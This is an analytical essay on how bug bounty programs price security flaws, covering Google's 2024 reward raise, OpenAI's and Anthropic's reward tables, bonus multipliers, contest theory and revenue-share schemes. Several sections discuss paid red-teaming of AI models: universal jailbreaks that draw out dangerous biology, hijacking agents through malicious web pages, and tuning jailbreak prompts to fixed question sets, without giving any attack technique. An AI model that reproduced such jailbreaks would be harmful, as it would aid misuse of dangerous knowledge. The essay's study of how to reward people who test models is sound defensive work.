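| | Bugs a month, before and after | Average pay, before and after | Elasticity | Cost per extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 | $11,500 |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 → 3.33 | $7,417 → $16,626 | 7.24 | $17,600 |
| All except Tier 0 | 35.0 → 45.0 | $1,451 → $3,253 | 0.23 | $9,600 |

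Only three of the 13 extra bugs a month came from Tier 0. Those three matter a great deal for security, but the elasticity hardly changes without them.

### What an extra bug costs

Because a raise also applies to bugs the company would have received anyway, an extra bug costs more than the new rate:

cost per extra bug = new average pay + old average pay ÷ elasticity

Across all bugs in Google's treated group, each additional bug cost about $11,500 ($4,175 + $1,507 ÷ 0.206). Monthly spending gives the same figure, as it rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 for 13 more bugs. More than $7,000 of the $11,500 came from paying more for bugs that researchers were already reporting at the old rates.

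For Tier 0, the second part of the formula is small. Google was receiving one such bug every three months, so it paid the raise on very few bugs that it would have received anyway. An extra bug cost about $17,600, only $1,000 more than the new average reward. This is a good argument for raising rewards where reports are rare, even if the true elasticity is well below 7. At the bottom of the confidence interval, an extra Tier 0 bug would still cost about $20,000.

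The overall figure is much less stable. Across the confidence interval for the elasticity, the cost of an extra bug ranges from about $7,500 to $21,300. The calculation also rests on some generous assumptions:

- Without the raise, Google would have kept receiving 35.4 bugs a month at an average of $1,507.
- The raise caused the whole increase.
- Checking reports and fixing bugs cost nothing.
- Google's own engineers and automated tools would not have found the extra bugs soon anyway.

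Wang and colleagues call the last of these a major open question. If Google would have caught half of the extra bugs itself within a few weeks, it paid nearly twice as much for each of the others. But a flaw that exposes many users' accounts could easily cost the company far more than $23,000, so even that price might be a bargain.

### Who responded

Wang and colleagues split the researchers into veterans, who had reported something before the raise, and newcomers. Veterans found fewer bugs in total after July 2024 than before, but the drop was about normal for a six-month period, since some researchers always leave or run out of ideas. Veterans also changed where they looked. They found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, and a smaller share of their bugs were in Google's ordinary applications.

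Newcomers found a larger share of bugs than in the previous six months or in the second half of 2023. The number of people submitting for the first time each month hardly changed, and the number who found at least one bug in their first six months grew only a little. Most of the increase came from a small group of newcomers who were much more productive than earlier arrivals. The result is a bit more convincing because it didn't depend on one lucky person.

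The paper explains this by dividing researchers into roughly two groups. Some come across a flaw while using a Google product for work or as a hobby. Once the reward is large enough to make writing a report worth the trouble, raising it further changes little for them. Others earn much of their income from finding flaws and compare what different companies pay. HackerOne's program managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners barely react to the size of the bounty, while the best researchers react more.

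This fits the data, but the data can't confirm it because Google's records don't show what the productive newcomers did before joining. They may have been experts who moved over from other companies' programs, or people much like earlier newcomers who worked harder for more money.

Wang and colleagues knew of no major competing program that changed its rewards during the study period. If Google mostly drew experts away from its rivals, several AI companies that raise rewards together will each gain less than Google did. The software industry might then pay more for about the same number of bugs.

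Google's total payouts across all its programs also grew faster than the number of researchers it paid. In 2024, the company paid $11.8 million to 660 researchers, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts the 2025 total at over $17 million. The number of paid researchers rose by only 13% that year, to 747, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. The average per paid researcher rose from about $17,900 to nearly $23,000.

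These totals cover a larger scale than the Google study, but they are much cruder because they combine programs with very different rates. Google (2025) counted 337 valid bugs in its Chrome browser in 2024 and paid the researchers who found them $3.4 million, about $10,100 per bug, more than twice the average in the treated group after the raise. If researchers moved between programs, the average payment per bug would change even if no program changed its rates.

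### Average pay moves with the mix of bugs

The same problem affects the elasticities. Both studies measure price as the average amount companies paid per flaw, which depends on which flaws researchers found as well as on the rates offered.

Suppose a program pays $500 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a major one. In one month it receives ten minor flaws and one major flaw, and pays an average of $1,364. The next month it receives ten minor flaws and two major ones, and the average is $2,083. The number of flaws has risen by 9% and average pay by 53%, so the measured elasticity is 0.17, even though the program hasn't changed its rates.

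Something like this seems to have happened in Google's untreated programs, where average pay rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although the reward tables stayed the same. With only about 15 bugs a month, a few expensive ones could have caused much of the increase.

One way to adjust for this is to assume that, without the raise, the treated programs would have followed the untreated ones, with 11% more bugs and 76% higher average pay. They would then have received 39.2 bugs a month at about $2,660 each. Measured against that baseline, the raise increased pay by 57% and bugs by 23%, for an elasticity of 0.41, twice the published 0.21. The cost per extra bug barely changes, at about $10,700, because both the extra bugs and the extra pay are smaller. The untreated programs are too small for this to replace the original estimate, but it shows that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of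 two for reasons unrelated to how researchers behave.

### Did the raise cause the increase?

Google also launched a new Cloud program in October 2024, three months after the raise, and the announcement may have attracted researchers by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore removed all Cloud bugs from before and after the raise, leaving 500 bugs from 266 researchers. The increase in the total number of bugs disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained significant.

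Publicity around Cloud, rather than the July raise, may have accounted for most of the growth in volume. Or the check may be unfair to the main program, since a large grant in December 2024 drew away some of its best researchers and the Cloud program had no such grant. Cloud bugs had also made up about 40% of the main program's total, so removing them discards a lot of information. It is therefore unclear whether the raise increased the number of bugs overall. If it didn't, the $11,500 figure is meaningless, because there are no extra bugs to divide the cost by.

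The comparison with untreated programs adds a little evidence. The gap between treated and untreated programs widened after July 2024, and it didn't widen in the same way when the researchers pretended that one of the untreated programs had received the raise. But with only three programs to compare, they consider this a visual check rather than a formal test.

The total number of bugs in the treated programs kept growing through September 2025, but high-merit bugs and bugs in Tier 0, the most important products, tapered off later in the year. Researchers may have quickly found the valuable bugs within reach and then struggled to find more. If so, the raise partly led researchers to report existing bugs sooner, and an elasticity measured over six months overstates how many bugs the higher rates will bring in each year. A company may still benefit from finding those bugs sooner, but it shouldn't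 expect 20 every six months.

In the 2025 data, bugs also increased in the untreated programs, partly because Google had opened AI products to the researchers in its abuse program. Most of the additional high-merit bugs in the untreated programs were in those products. AI companies can apparently get more and better reports by giving researchers something new to examine.

Google's spending on AI flaws also grew from a very low base. In 2024 it received about 150 AI reports and paid $55,000 for them, MediaPost reported, and one in six led to an important improvement, or roughly $2,200 per improvement. Total AI-related payments had reached $890,000 by the end of 2025, including $350,000 from the dedicated AI program, according to TechRadar. Because Google changed its products, scope and rewards for AI flaws over this time, the growth is weak evidence of how researchers respond to reward size.

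### Similar estimates, different advice

The two elasticities suggest that doubling pay at a typical company increases the number of flaws found by about a fifth. Their agreement is partly a coincidence of method, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears. The HackerOne figure applies to a median program with four reports a month and would be much lower at Google's volume. Both studies also use average pay, which can lower the estimate, as the example above shows. The counts differ somewhat too, because HackerOne's figures are valid reports and Google's are separate bugs left after triage.

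Sridhar and Ng conclude that small companies with little money can still benefit from a bounty, because researchers seem to be motivated mainly by things other than pay. Company size and fame made little practical difference in their data. A company at the 75th percentile of revenue received only about 0.05 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that Google could get still more valuable bugs by raising rewards again.

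Both studies can be right, because the HackerOne study could not detect the effect that the Google study found. Suppose a raise leads a good researcher to report one very serious flaw a month instead of three minor ones. The company is better off, but the HackerOne regression would show only higher pay and fewer reports. A low elasticity of report volume is therefore poor evidence that money doesn't matter. It more strongly supports the conclusion that a general raise is a wasteful way to buy more reports of minor flaws.

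The HackerOne estimate supports starting with modest bounties at a small AI company, but it gives no reason to keep them modest for a flaw that would expose every customer's conversations. The Google result supports paying a lot for such a flaw, but its best evidence is 26 bugs at one of the world's most famous companies. A smaller company can't assume that experts will notice or care if it raises its bounties.

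Neither study covers jailbreaks or other failures of a model's safeguards. Sridhar and Ng's data end before chatbots were common, and Google raised bounties for conventional security flaws. Experts probably move toward better-paid targets in AI security too, but the size of the response may differ, especially if a program counts each new wording of a jailbreak as a separate find.

### OpenAI's count of rewarded reports

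The closest thing to an AI case is OpenAI's bounty program, announced in April 2023. By that June, more than 4,500 researchers had signed up, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, but the program had accepted only 50 vulnerabilities. Casey Ellis, founder of Bugcrowd, which hosts the program, called the first response "noisy" and said OpenAI had few systems exposed to the internet for researchers to attack.

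In March 2025 OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000. News outlets reported the running total of rewarded flaws several times before and after the increase. The first figure below comes from Fortune (2023), the March 2025 figure from eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), and the last row from Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

| Date | Flaws rewarded so far | Average payout |
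|---|---|---|
| April 12, 2023 | 14 | $1,287.50 |
| Mid-June 2023 | 50 | about $786 |
| Late March 2025 | 209 | not given |
| Late March 2026 | 409 | not given |
| A few days later | 417 | $590.95 over the last three months |

OpenAI rewarded about nine flaws a month in the two years before the higher maximum and about 17 a month in the year after it. Programs usually slow down with age, so this increase is more impressive than it looks. If the rate of discovery falls with a program's age t as t^−0.4, as Maillart and colleagues estimated, the running total grows as t^0.6. Starting from 50 flaws in mid-June 2023, that curve gives about 210 by late March 2025, almost exactly the actual number. It gives about 270 by March 2026, but OpenAI had rewarded 409 by then.

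The new maximum probably doesn't explain most of this. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reserved the $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings," which very few researchers could expect to make. The program's ordinary range had been $200 to $6,500. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports an example OpenAI gave in November 2026, in which the earlier reward was $6,500 for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. So the top of the ordinary range apparently stayed at $6,500 for about a year and a half after the maximum rose.

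The average payout in early 2026 was also about a quarter lower than in mid-2023. Neither the maximum nor the average payout gives a meaningful elasticity. The maximum gives 0.22, which is close to the two studies' results, but almost nobody receives that amount. The average gives about −3.5, which would imply that researchers worked harder because OpenAI paid them less, but the mix of flaws differed between the two periods.

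OpenAI was also changing in other ways. When it raised the maximum, it offered temporary bonuses, including $400 to $13,000 for access-control flaws reported by the end of April 2025, according to eWeek. It had recently introduced the agents Operator and deep research, and ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users. Newer products such as the Atlas browser gave researchers more to attack, and better AI tools probably made some flaws easier to find. There is no comparable OpenAI program without the increase, and the totals don't measure the flaws' severity or the number of people searching for them. The totals also leave out model behavior, which the security program didn't cover.

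A better test began in November 2026, when OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, according to Pogorelec. This affects far more researchers than a higher maximum does. In OpenAI's example, the one-click account takeover would now earn $51,577, including bonuses.

As a rough illustration, if OpenAI's average payout rose from $591 to about $2,360 and the elasticity of 0.2 from the two studies held, OpenAI would reward about 27 flaws a month instead of 17, and each extra flaw would cost about $5,300. The studies give little basis for predicting the effect of such a large raise, so the real figure could be quite different. If researchers respond as they did at Google, the change in critical flaws will matter more than the change in the total.

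Even this test won't be clean, because OpenAI introduced loyalty bonuses, extra pay for high-quality reports and special campaigns at the same time, and any of these could also increase reports. It is also applying the new ranges to reports that were already awaiting a decision and topping up some bounties from the previous 30 days, so average pay will rise for flaws that researchers found before they knew about the raise. A fair comparison would have to date each flaw by when the researcher submitted it, as Wang and colleagues did, and follow the same types of flaw for many months.

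## How cash tiers, bonuses and prizes direct effort

Researchers choose their targets by comparing individual rewards, so a company can redirect their effort without changing the average it pays. It can pay more for important products and severe flaws, add a bonus for a good report or a long track record, or offer a prize to the first person who completes a hard challenge. All of these can also let researchers earn more without making the product safer.

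### What AI programs pay now

| Program | Date of figures | What earns the reward | Maximum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | November 2026 | Critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT | $30,000 before bonuses | Pogorelec |
| OpenAI, security | November 2026 | Exceptional critical flaw | $100,000, or $171,925 with bonuses | Clubic |
| OpenAI, safety | March 2026 | Severe, consistently reproducible abuse or safety flaw, with suggested fixes | $7,500 | SecurityWeek |
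| OpenAI, biology | July 2026 | Universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety tests | $50,000 | OpenAI |
| Google, AI products | October 2025 | Attack that alters a victim's account or data in a flagship product | $20,000 | SecurityWeek |
| Google, websites and apps | February 2025 | Running code on Google's most sensitive servers | $101,010, or $151,515 for an exceptional report | Google |
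| Anthropic, model safety | March 2026 | New universal jailbreak that draws out harmful biology | $35,000 | Anthropic |

OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that draws out dangerous information about biology, but no more than $7,500 under its safety program for an attack that takes over another person's agent. OpenAI can move a report to its security program, where it may earn more, so researchers have a reason to describe a hijacked agent as a failure of access control. Google removed most of that incentive from its AI program by having one panel review all the reports and pay the highest amount available in either the abuse table or the security table.

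Typical payments can be far below the maximum. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's safety program had rewarded only six flaws, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already robust, but also suggests that too few researchers knew about the program or that OpenAI was keeping payouts down. Six rewards are too few to show which explanation is right, but a researcher deciding where to spend a week should probably give the $250 average more weight than the $7,500 maximum.

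### Paying by target and severity

Google sets most rewards for its websites and apps with a grid. The columns rank targets by importance, and the rows rank flaws by the access they give an attacker. A flaw that lets an attacker run code in a victim's browser earns $20,000 on the most sensitive domains, $10,000 in an ordinary Google application and $200 on the lowest-priority sites. On cash alone, the most sensitive domains are the better target unless such a flaw takes more than twice as long to find there as in an ordinary application, or more than 100 times as long as on the lowest-priority sites.

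Google's AI reward table is flatter across products. An attack that alters a victim's data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, such as the developer tool AI Studio. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in both. A researcher looking for leaks therefore has no financial reason to prefer the flagship products, and may well avoid them if others have already searched them heavily. That's fine if Google cares equally about both groups of products, but it does little to direct researchers to the ones most people use.

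Google pays more for a memory corruption bug in Chrome when the researcher demonstrates more control. These bugs let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. In October, Google raised the base reward for them fourfold, to $2,000, according to Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026). In the browser's most privileged parts, a researcher can earn up to $4,000 for an improper read or a crash, up to $10,000 for a write, and up to $20,000 for a controlled write demonstrated from a web page, which proves that an attacker could really use the bug.

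Bonuses for demonstrating an exploit need repricing when the demonstrations get easier to produce. In April 2026 Google withdrew special bonuses for showing that a flaw could be used to run code in the part of Chrome that draws web pages, because AI had made such demonstrations almost routine, according to OKdiario's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* (2026) reports that Google also shifted rewards toward flaws that automated tools struggle to find.

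Every large step in a reward table gives researchers a reason to exaggerate. A researcher may claim that a $4,000 crash could become a $20,000 attack, or split one underlying mistake into several reports. Google guards against exaggeration by judging the impact a report demonstrates rather than what might be possible. That rule alone would give researchers a reason to hold back a weak flaw while they looked for a second one to combine with it, leaving users exposed. So Google also asks researchers to report at once, says its panel will consider the maximum impact, and will reconsider an award if the researcher later shows a worse attack.

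Those rules leave a lot to the panel's judgment, and the company has an incentive to rate flaws low. Google's reviewers can cut a reward by fixed steps, for example from $5,000 to $3,133.70, if an attack needs significant help from the victim or is unlikely to work in practice. They can apply several cuts to one report. Under a policy described in Google's *Expanding Transparency*, reports submitted from December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more will generally become public once Google has fixed the flaw. This should make the panel's decisions easier to check, because researchers who think Google underpaid them will be able to cite similar cases, although few smaller awards will be public.

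### How OpenAI's bonuses multiply

OpenAI's November 2026 table starts with a base bounty and multiplies it:

reward = base × report quality × priority × loyalty

The priority multiplier applies to targets OpenAI wants tested, such as recently launched features. For the $171,925 example, Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a base of $100,000, a multiplier of 1.30 for a recent feature and one of 1.15 for a high-quality report, which leaves 1.15 for the top loyalty tier. The same multipliers on a $30,000 base give $51,577.50, which matches OpenAI's example of a one-click account takeover.

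| One-click account takeover | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base bounty | | $30,000 |
| High-quality report | 1.15 | $34,500 |
| Recently launched feature | 1.30 | $44,850 |
| Top loyalty tier | 1.15 | $51,577.50 |

The old reward for this flaw was $6,500, so the reward in the example is almost eight times as large. A newcomer with no history with OpenAI who reported the same flaw in an older feature and wrote it up well would get $34,500, about five times the old amount.

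### Paying for better reports

A quality bonus is supposed to save the company work. OpenAI wants a reliable demonstration that isolates the bug and shows when an attacker could exploit it, to help its engineers develop a fix. Google's multipliers are much larger. An exceptional report earns 1.5 times the normal amount and must include a root cause analysis and a patch or another effective remedy. A poor report earns half the normal amount, so the same flaw can pay three times as much if the report is exceptional.

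Multipliers base the reward for careful writing on the severity of the flaw, not the work involved. In Google's examples, an exceptional report earns an extra $50,505 if it is about running code on the login server, but only $100 if it is about a barely exploitable flaw at an acquired company, even though each analysis may have taken a day. Researchers will sensibly take care over severe flaws and rush minor ones, so the company gets the least help with the reports it receives most often. A fixed payment would do more to improve those reports. Chrome now offers something like this, a flat $2,000 for medium-severity flaws outside memory corruption if the report includes a fix or leads directly to one.

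A researcher who stops to improve a report may also no longer be the first to file it. Suppose a better write-up takes three more days. With a 15% bonus, the delay raises the researcher's expected payout only if the chance that nobody else reports the flaw in the meantime is above 87%. With a 50% bonus, the chance must be above 67%. Companies can avoid this conflict by dating the claim from the first short report and letting the researcher add the analysis later.

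A bonus for quality can also end up rewarding length. The bug reports Google receives have become three times longer on average since 2023, as researchers increasingly use AI agents to write them. A reviewer who rewards polish would now mostly be paying for writing done by software. Demonstrations and patches are harder to fake because the triager can test them. But a correct patch is worth less to a company that could have produced it itself. Google said in spring 2026 that its internal tools already help it explain bugs and suggest fixes automatically, although it kept extra pay for researchers who propose patches.

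### Campaigns and back pay

Temporary bonuses draw researchers to a chosen product without permanently raising its rewards. Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* describe percentage bonuses, introduced in June 2023, for reports on named targets submitted within set dates. Google's general rules list a bonus of 75%. OpenAI plans short campaigns with separate pools of money for testing newly launched features. Live events concentrate effort even more. One Google event for AI flaws produced 70 valid reports and $400,000 in payouts, according to TechRadar, or about $5,700 a report.

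Researchers can game a campaign by saving up flaws for it. A researcher who holds a $10,000 flaw and expects a 50% bonus next month gains by waiting if the chance of someone else reporting it first is below a third. The company then pays more to hear about the flaw later. OpenAI's focus on new features helps, because nobody can have stockpiled flaws in a feature that has just been released. Announcing campaigns without warning would also help, but researchers need some notice to plan their time, and Google announces its targets in advance.

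General raises create the same temptation on a larger scale. If researchers expect a company to quadruple its bounties soon, they have reason to delay their reports until just afterwards. OpenAI's back pay for pending reports and for bounties from the previous 30 days weakens that incentive. Back pay can't produce more work on flaws that researchers have already reported, but it reassures them that they won't lose much by reporting before the next raise.

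The cutoffs for back pay can treat similar reports very differently. Counting base pay alone, someone who received $6,500 for a one-click takeover 29 days before OpenAI's announcement would be due another $23,500, while someone paid 31 days before it would get nothing more. Chrome's October 2026 rules cover reports submitted after April 30 that were still in the evaluation queue, so a researcher whose report Google processed quickly may have earned less than one whose report stayed in the queue all summer. Basing eligibility for back pay on the submission date would be fairer and would better serve its purpose, since researchers might otherwise delay submitting.

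### Paying people to stay

OpenAI's loyalty program has five tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones. The company calls its top tier 31337, an old hacker spelling of "elite". Regular contributors know the product and what its reviewers want to see, and an AI company presumably wants to keep that knowledge from rival programs.

A 15% bonus is probably too small to keep someone who is running out of ideas. By Maillart and colleagues' estimates, a researcher's expected payoff within one program falls by about 27% each time their number of finds doubles. With a 15% bonus, it would still fall by roughly 16%. The bonus seems more likely to matter to experts who still have ideas and are choosing between OpenAI and another company with similar rewards.

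Loyalty bonuses also go to people who would have stayed anyway, and they don't reward a first report. That is a weakness, because much of the gain after Google's 2024 raise came from a few productive newcomers. OpenAI's far larger increase in base bounties does reach newcomers, and the existing evidence favors putting any additional money there too.

If a company promotes researchers to higher bonus tiers based on how many reports they file, they can split one flaw into several reports, file trivial ones or pool their findings under one account. They might also delay reporting a serious flaw until they are promoted. If the next tier's bonus is 15 percentage points higher, someone with a $30,000 flaw could gain $4,500 by filing a few minor reports first, while the serious flaw stays open. Counting severity and the share of valid reports towards promotion would reduce padding. Applying the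 new tier's bonus to the report that earns the promotion would remove the reason to delay.

### A prize for the first complete success

OpenAI's biology bounties set a harder target by asking for one jailbreak that gets the model to answer all of a fixed set of dangerous questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak got all five questions answered from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July the company raised the reward to $50,000 and no longer specified that only the first success would earn it, so a second person with a different jailbreak might now get paid too.

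A prize for only the first finisher rewards speed. It also means the company doesn't have to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, because there is only one winner. But everyone else works unpaid, and in this case the confidentiality agreement stops them from publishing what they tried.

Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions for prizes, explains who stays away. In one standard model, each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the total useful effort. Suppose three equally good experts compete for $25,000 and value their time at $50 an hour. Each works until another hour would cost more than it adds to their expected winnings, which happens at about 111 hours. With 333 expert hours in total, the first hour of expert-quality work by anyone else adds about $25,000 ÷ 333, or $75, to that person's expected winnings. A student who values their time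 at $25 an hour but needs four hours to match one expert hour should stay out, because that work would take $100 worth of their time.

Doubling the prize doesn't change this, because the experts would double their hours and an additional expert hour would still be worth $75 ($50,000 ÷ 667). With ten experts instead of three, it would be worth only about $56, so even slightly weaker researchers would stay out. In this model, a bigger prize leads people who already expect to do well to work more, but it doesn't attract new participants.

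The model assumes that somebody always wins. If the safeguards are so good that everyone will probably fail, rivals hardly reduce each other's chances, and doubling the prize roughly doubles what each person can expect to win. OpenAI's prize increase may therefore have attracted some new applicants. Whether it did depends on how hard they think the challenge is, which outsiders can't easily judge.

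Partial awards give weaker entrants something they can realistically win. Suppose a newcomer would spend 40 hours, worth $1,000, for a 2% chance at the $25,000 prize. The expected reward is $500, less than the time is worth. A guaranteed $2,500 for clearing three of five questions, which the newcomer has a 25% chance of doing, would raise the expected reward to $1,125 and make entering worthwhile. But if the newcomer thinks the company will pay such awards only half the time, the expected reward falls to about $810 and the newcomer stays away. If the money for partial awards comes out of the main prize, experts will work less.

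OpenAI has moved away from guaranteed second prizes. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) promised $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several different prompts, and $25,000 for doing so with one. Under the 2026 rules, OpenAI guarantees only the full reward and may grant smaller awards at its discretion. This lets the company pay for results it didn't anticipate, but an award that isn't guaranteed is a poor way to persuade researchers to start.

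Partial awards can also affect when people report. Someone who has cleared three questions may not want to tell the company, which could block the technique before they finish. If they have a 20% chance of completing the challenge and winning $50,000, keeping quiet is worth about $10,000, before accounting for the further work. A smaller award won't persuade them to report. To encourage early reporting, the company could let them keep testing on an unpatched copy of the model, or count a later success that builds on the reported technique.

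Anthropic's design lets several researchers win more easily. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. The maximum was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025. A researcher who comes second with a different technique can still earn the full amount, so competition is less likely to discourage people. However, Anthropic has to decide what counts as new, and researchers have a reason to present small variations as separate discoveries.

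Google offered up to $250,000 for a full chain of flaws that takes an attacker from a web page through Chrome's defenses, but limited these bonuses to four. Researchers had claimed all four by October 2026. Offering several equal prizes is a compromise that keeps researchers competing after the first success while capping Google's spending. However, anyone halfway through building a fifth chain loses most of the expected payment and might consider other buyers' offers.

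### Rating severity when the harm is uncertain

All of these designs except a fixed prize need a severity rating. For an ordinary flaw, the reviewer can ask what an attacker could read or change. The harm from a jailbreak depends on who uses the answer and whether it adds to what they could already do. Suppose ten malicious people a year would use a biology jailbreak, and a successful attack would cause $1 billion in damage. If the jailbreak gives each of them an extra one-in-10,000 chance of success, the expected harm is $1 million a year. If the extra chance is one in a million, the expected harm is $10,000 a year. Experts could easily disagree by that factor of 100, and they can't run a test to find out who is right.

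Companies therefore score what they can observe. Anthropic's draft scale for cyberattack jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. No agreed framework existed when Anthropic proposed it. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), security researcher Chema Alonso describes a HackerOne bounty that uses the scale. Alonso welcomes the scale because many papers on jailbreaks measure impact only by how many normally blocked prompts get through.

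Even a better severity scale shouldn't set payments on its own, because one of its four measures is how easily other people could discover the technique. An easily discovered jailbreak is more dangerous, so it should score higher, but it probably also took less skill to find. If payment followed the score exactly, a researcher might earn more for an obvious trick than for months of original work with the same effect. The obvious trick may well deserve to be fixed sooner, but to attract people who can find the obscure one, the company has to pay for difficulty as well.

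Success rates raise a similar problem. OpenAI's 50% rule for hijacked agents has an exception for less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues for a much lower threshold, since a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once. This is persuasive for jailbreaks, where the attacker can keep trying unless the company notices and bans the account, but less so for a malicious web page that each victim's agent reads once. Halving the page's success rate roughly halves the number of victims, so for such attacks a reward that falls with the success rate would make more sense than a cutoff.

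Fixed question sets give a clear result, but researchers can tune a jailbreak to the questions. A prompt that works on 60% of dangerous questions isn't universal, but if its successes are independent, it has about an 8% chance of clearing a set of five and a 0.6% chance of clearing a set of ten. Someone who tries 30 variations has a 91% chance of clearing the five and a 17% chance of clearing the ten. OpenAI's 2025 challenge had ten questions and its spring 2026 challenge had five. The newer questions may be harder, and triggering moderation now spoils an attempt, so the shorter set doesn't necessarily make the prize easier to win. A company can check for tuning by trying the winning prompt on questions the researcher has never seen.

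Google decided that it couldn't yet price jailbreaks. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes the company's plan to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks instead, partly to learn how to rate their impact. A grant pays for the search whether or not it finds anything, so nobody has to agree on severity beforehand, but the company again has to pick the right researcher in advance.

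## Revenue shares and other payments tied to later value

A company that can't price a finding can promise to pay for it once its value is clearer. This could suit AI flaws, since a new way around a model's safeguards may turn out to be a curiosity or the basis of a product that many customers buy. It could also suit a small company with little cash, which can offer a share of future income.

In return, the researcher takes on risks that a fixed bounty leaves with the company. The income may take years to arrive or never arrive, and the researcher usually has to trust the company's accounts of how much came in. Economists generally favor paying people a share of income when their later effort affects it, as with a salesperson on commission. But a researcher's work is mostly over once they submit the report, so a share exposes them to risks they can do little to influence.

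Some companies with cash have moved toward fixed payments. In July 2026, GitHub replaced its reward ranges with a single amount for each severity level, from $250 for low to $10,000 for critical, because the ranges left researchers uncertain and made extra work for staff (GitHub, 2026). If a published range puts researchers off, a percentage of an unknown sum would presumably put them off more.

### Two percent of what?

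CygnusAlpha's *Security Research Program* is a rare example of a revenue share for AI flaws. The company runs generative AI systems and sets its rewards in Indian rupees. For findings it considers novel, it adds to its other rewards a 2% share of revenue, up to ₹50,000 (a little over $500):

payment = 2% × qualifying revenue, up to ₹50,000

The 2% share reaches its ₹50,000 cap at ₹2.5 million of revenue. Above that point, it is a fixed fee that the company pays late. A company that expects to earn more than that could instead promise ₹50,000 on a set date.

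CygnusAlpha does not specify which revenue counts, for how long, or when it will pay. If all its revenue counts and it takes in ₹1 million a month, the researcher earns the full amount in about ten weeks. If only the affected product counts and it brings in ₹50,000 a month, earning the full amount takes more than four years. If the share also expires after one year, the researcher gets only ₹12,000.

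The next table puts invented odds on the revenue.

| Qualifying revenue | Chance | Payment | Payment if there were no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | ₹0 | ₹0 |
| ₹1 million | 30% | ₹20,000 | ₹20,000 |
| ₹2.5 million | 20% | ₹50,000 | ₹50,000 |
| ₹10 million | 10% | ₹50,000 | ₹200,000 |
| Average | | ₹21,000 | ₹36,000 |

Average revenue in this example is ₹1.8 million, and 2% of that is ₹36,000, which is far more than the share is worth. Even ₹21,000 is too high, because it ignores the delay and the risk that the company won't pay. If the money comes after a year, the researcher would want 20% more to wait that long, and there is an 80% chance that the company pays as promised, the offer is worth ₹14,000 today (₹21,000 × 0.8 ÷ 1.2). Most people would probably accept a somewhat smaller guaranteed payment instead, because on these odds the share has a 52% chance of paying nothing.

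The deal may not be good for the company either. If it keeps its word, it pays an average of ₹21,000 in a year for something the researcher values at ₹14,000 now. That makes sense only if raising cash today would cost the company more than 50% a year. This may well be true of a struggling startup, and CygnusAlpha says it has constraints. It offers payment plans, consulting exchanges or introductions to clients to researchers who need cash. A payment plan with fixed dates would deal with the cash shortage and leave the researcher with less of the risk.

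The cap limits how much a company can owe if it makes this promise to many researchers. Ten researchers could together be owed a fifth of its revenue without the cap, but at most ₹500,000 in total with it.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what a finding is worth, and a larger cap wouldn't fix that. Fixing a flaw mostly prevents losses and rarely creates sales. A researcher could earn nothing for a dangerous flaw in a free product and the maximum for a harmless but novel one in a popular product. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* advises companies to set bounty budgets from their own estimates of what a breach would cost and from outside evidence of what an exploit is worth to attackers. A company can estimate both on the day the report arrives.

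### Payment for each detection

Detectify, which sells automated security scanning, ties researchers' pay to detections, which are easier to count than revenue. A researcher submits a flaw in widely used software with proof that it can be exploited, and Detectify turns it into an automated test called a module. The researcher earns money each time the module finds the flaw for the first time in a customer's web application, so one customer with several applications can generate several payments (Detectify, 2020).

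Detectify originally paid a fixed amount on acceptance as well. From November 2023, it phased out that payment and doubled the rates per hit to $200 for critical flaws, $100 for high-severity ones and $40 for medium ones (Detectify, 2023). A critical module with 100 hits would earn $20,000. Previously unknown flaws earn a one-time bonus of $300 if critical and $200 if high-severity.

The change moved risk onto researchers, since a module that finds nothing now earns nothing beyond any such bonus. But Detectify also gives them a list of the technologies it has detected at its customers in the last three months, so they can judge the risk and avoid products that hardly any customers use. CygnusAlpha's researchers have no equivalent way to judge their risk.

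Payment per hit also encourages researchers to look for flaws in common software. A critical flaw that affects a single customer earns $200, however much damage it could do there. This payment method suits Detectify, which sells the same tests to everyone, but would be a bad way for one company to reward reports of flaws in its own systems.

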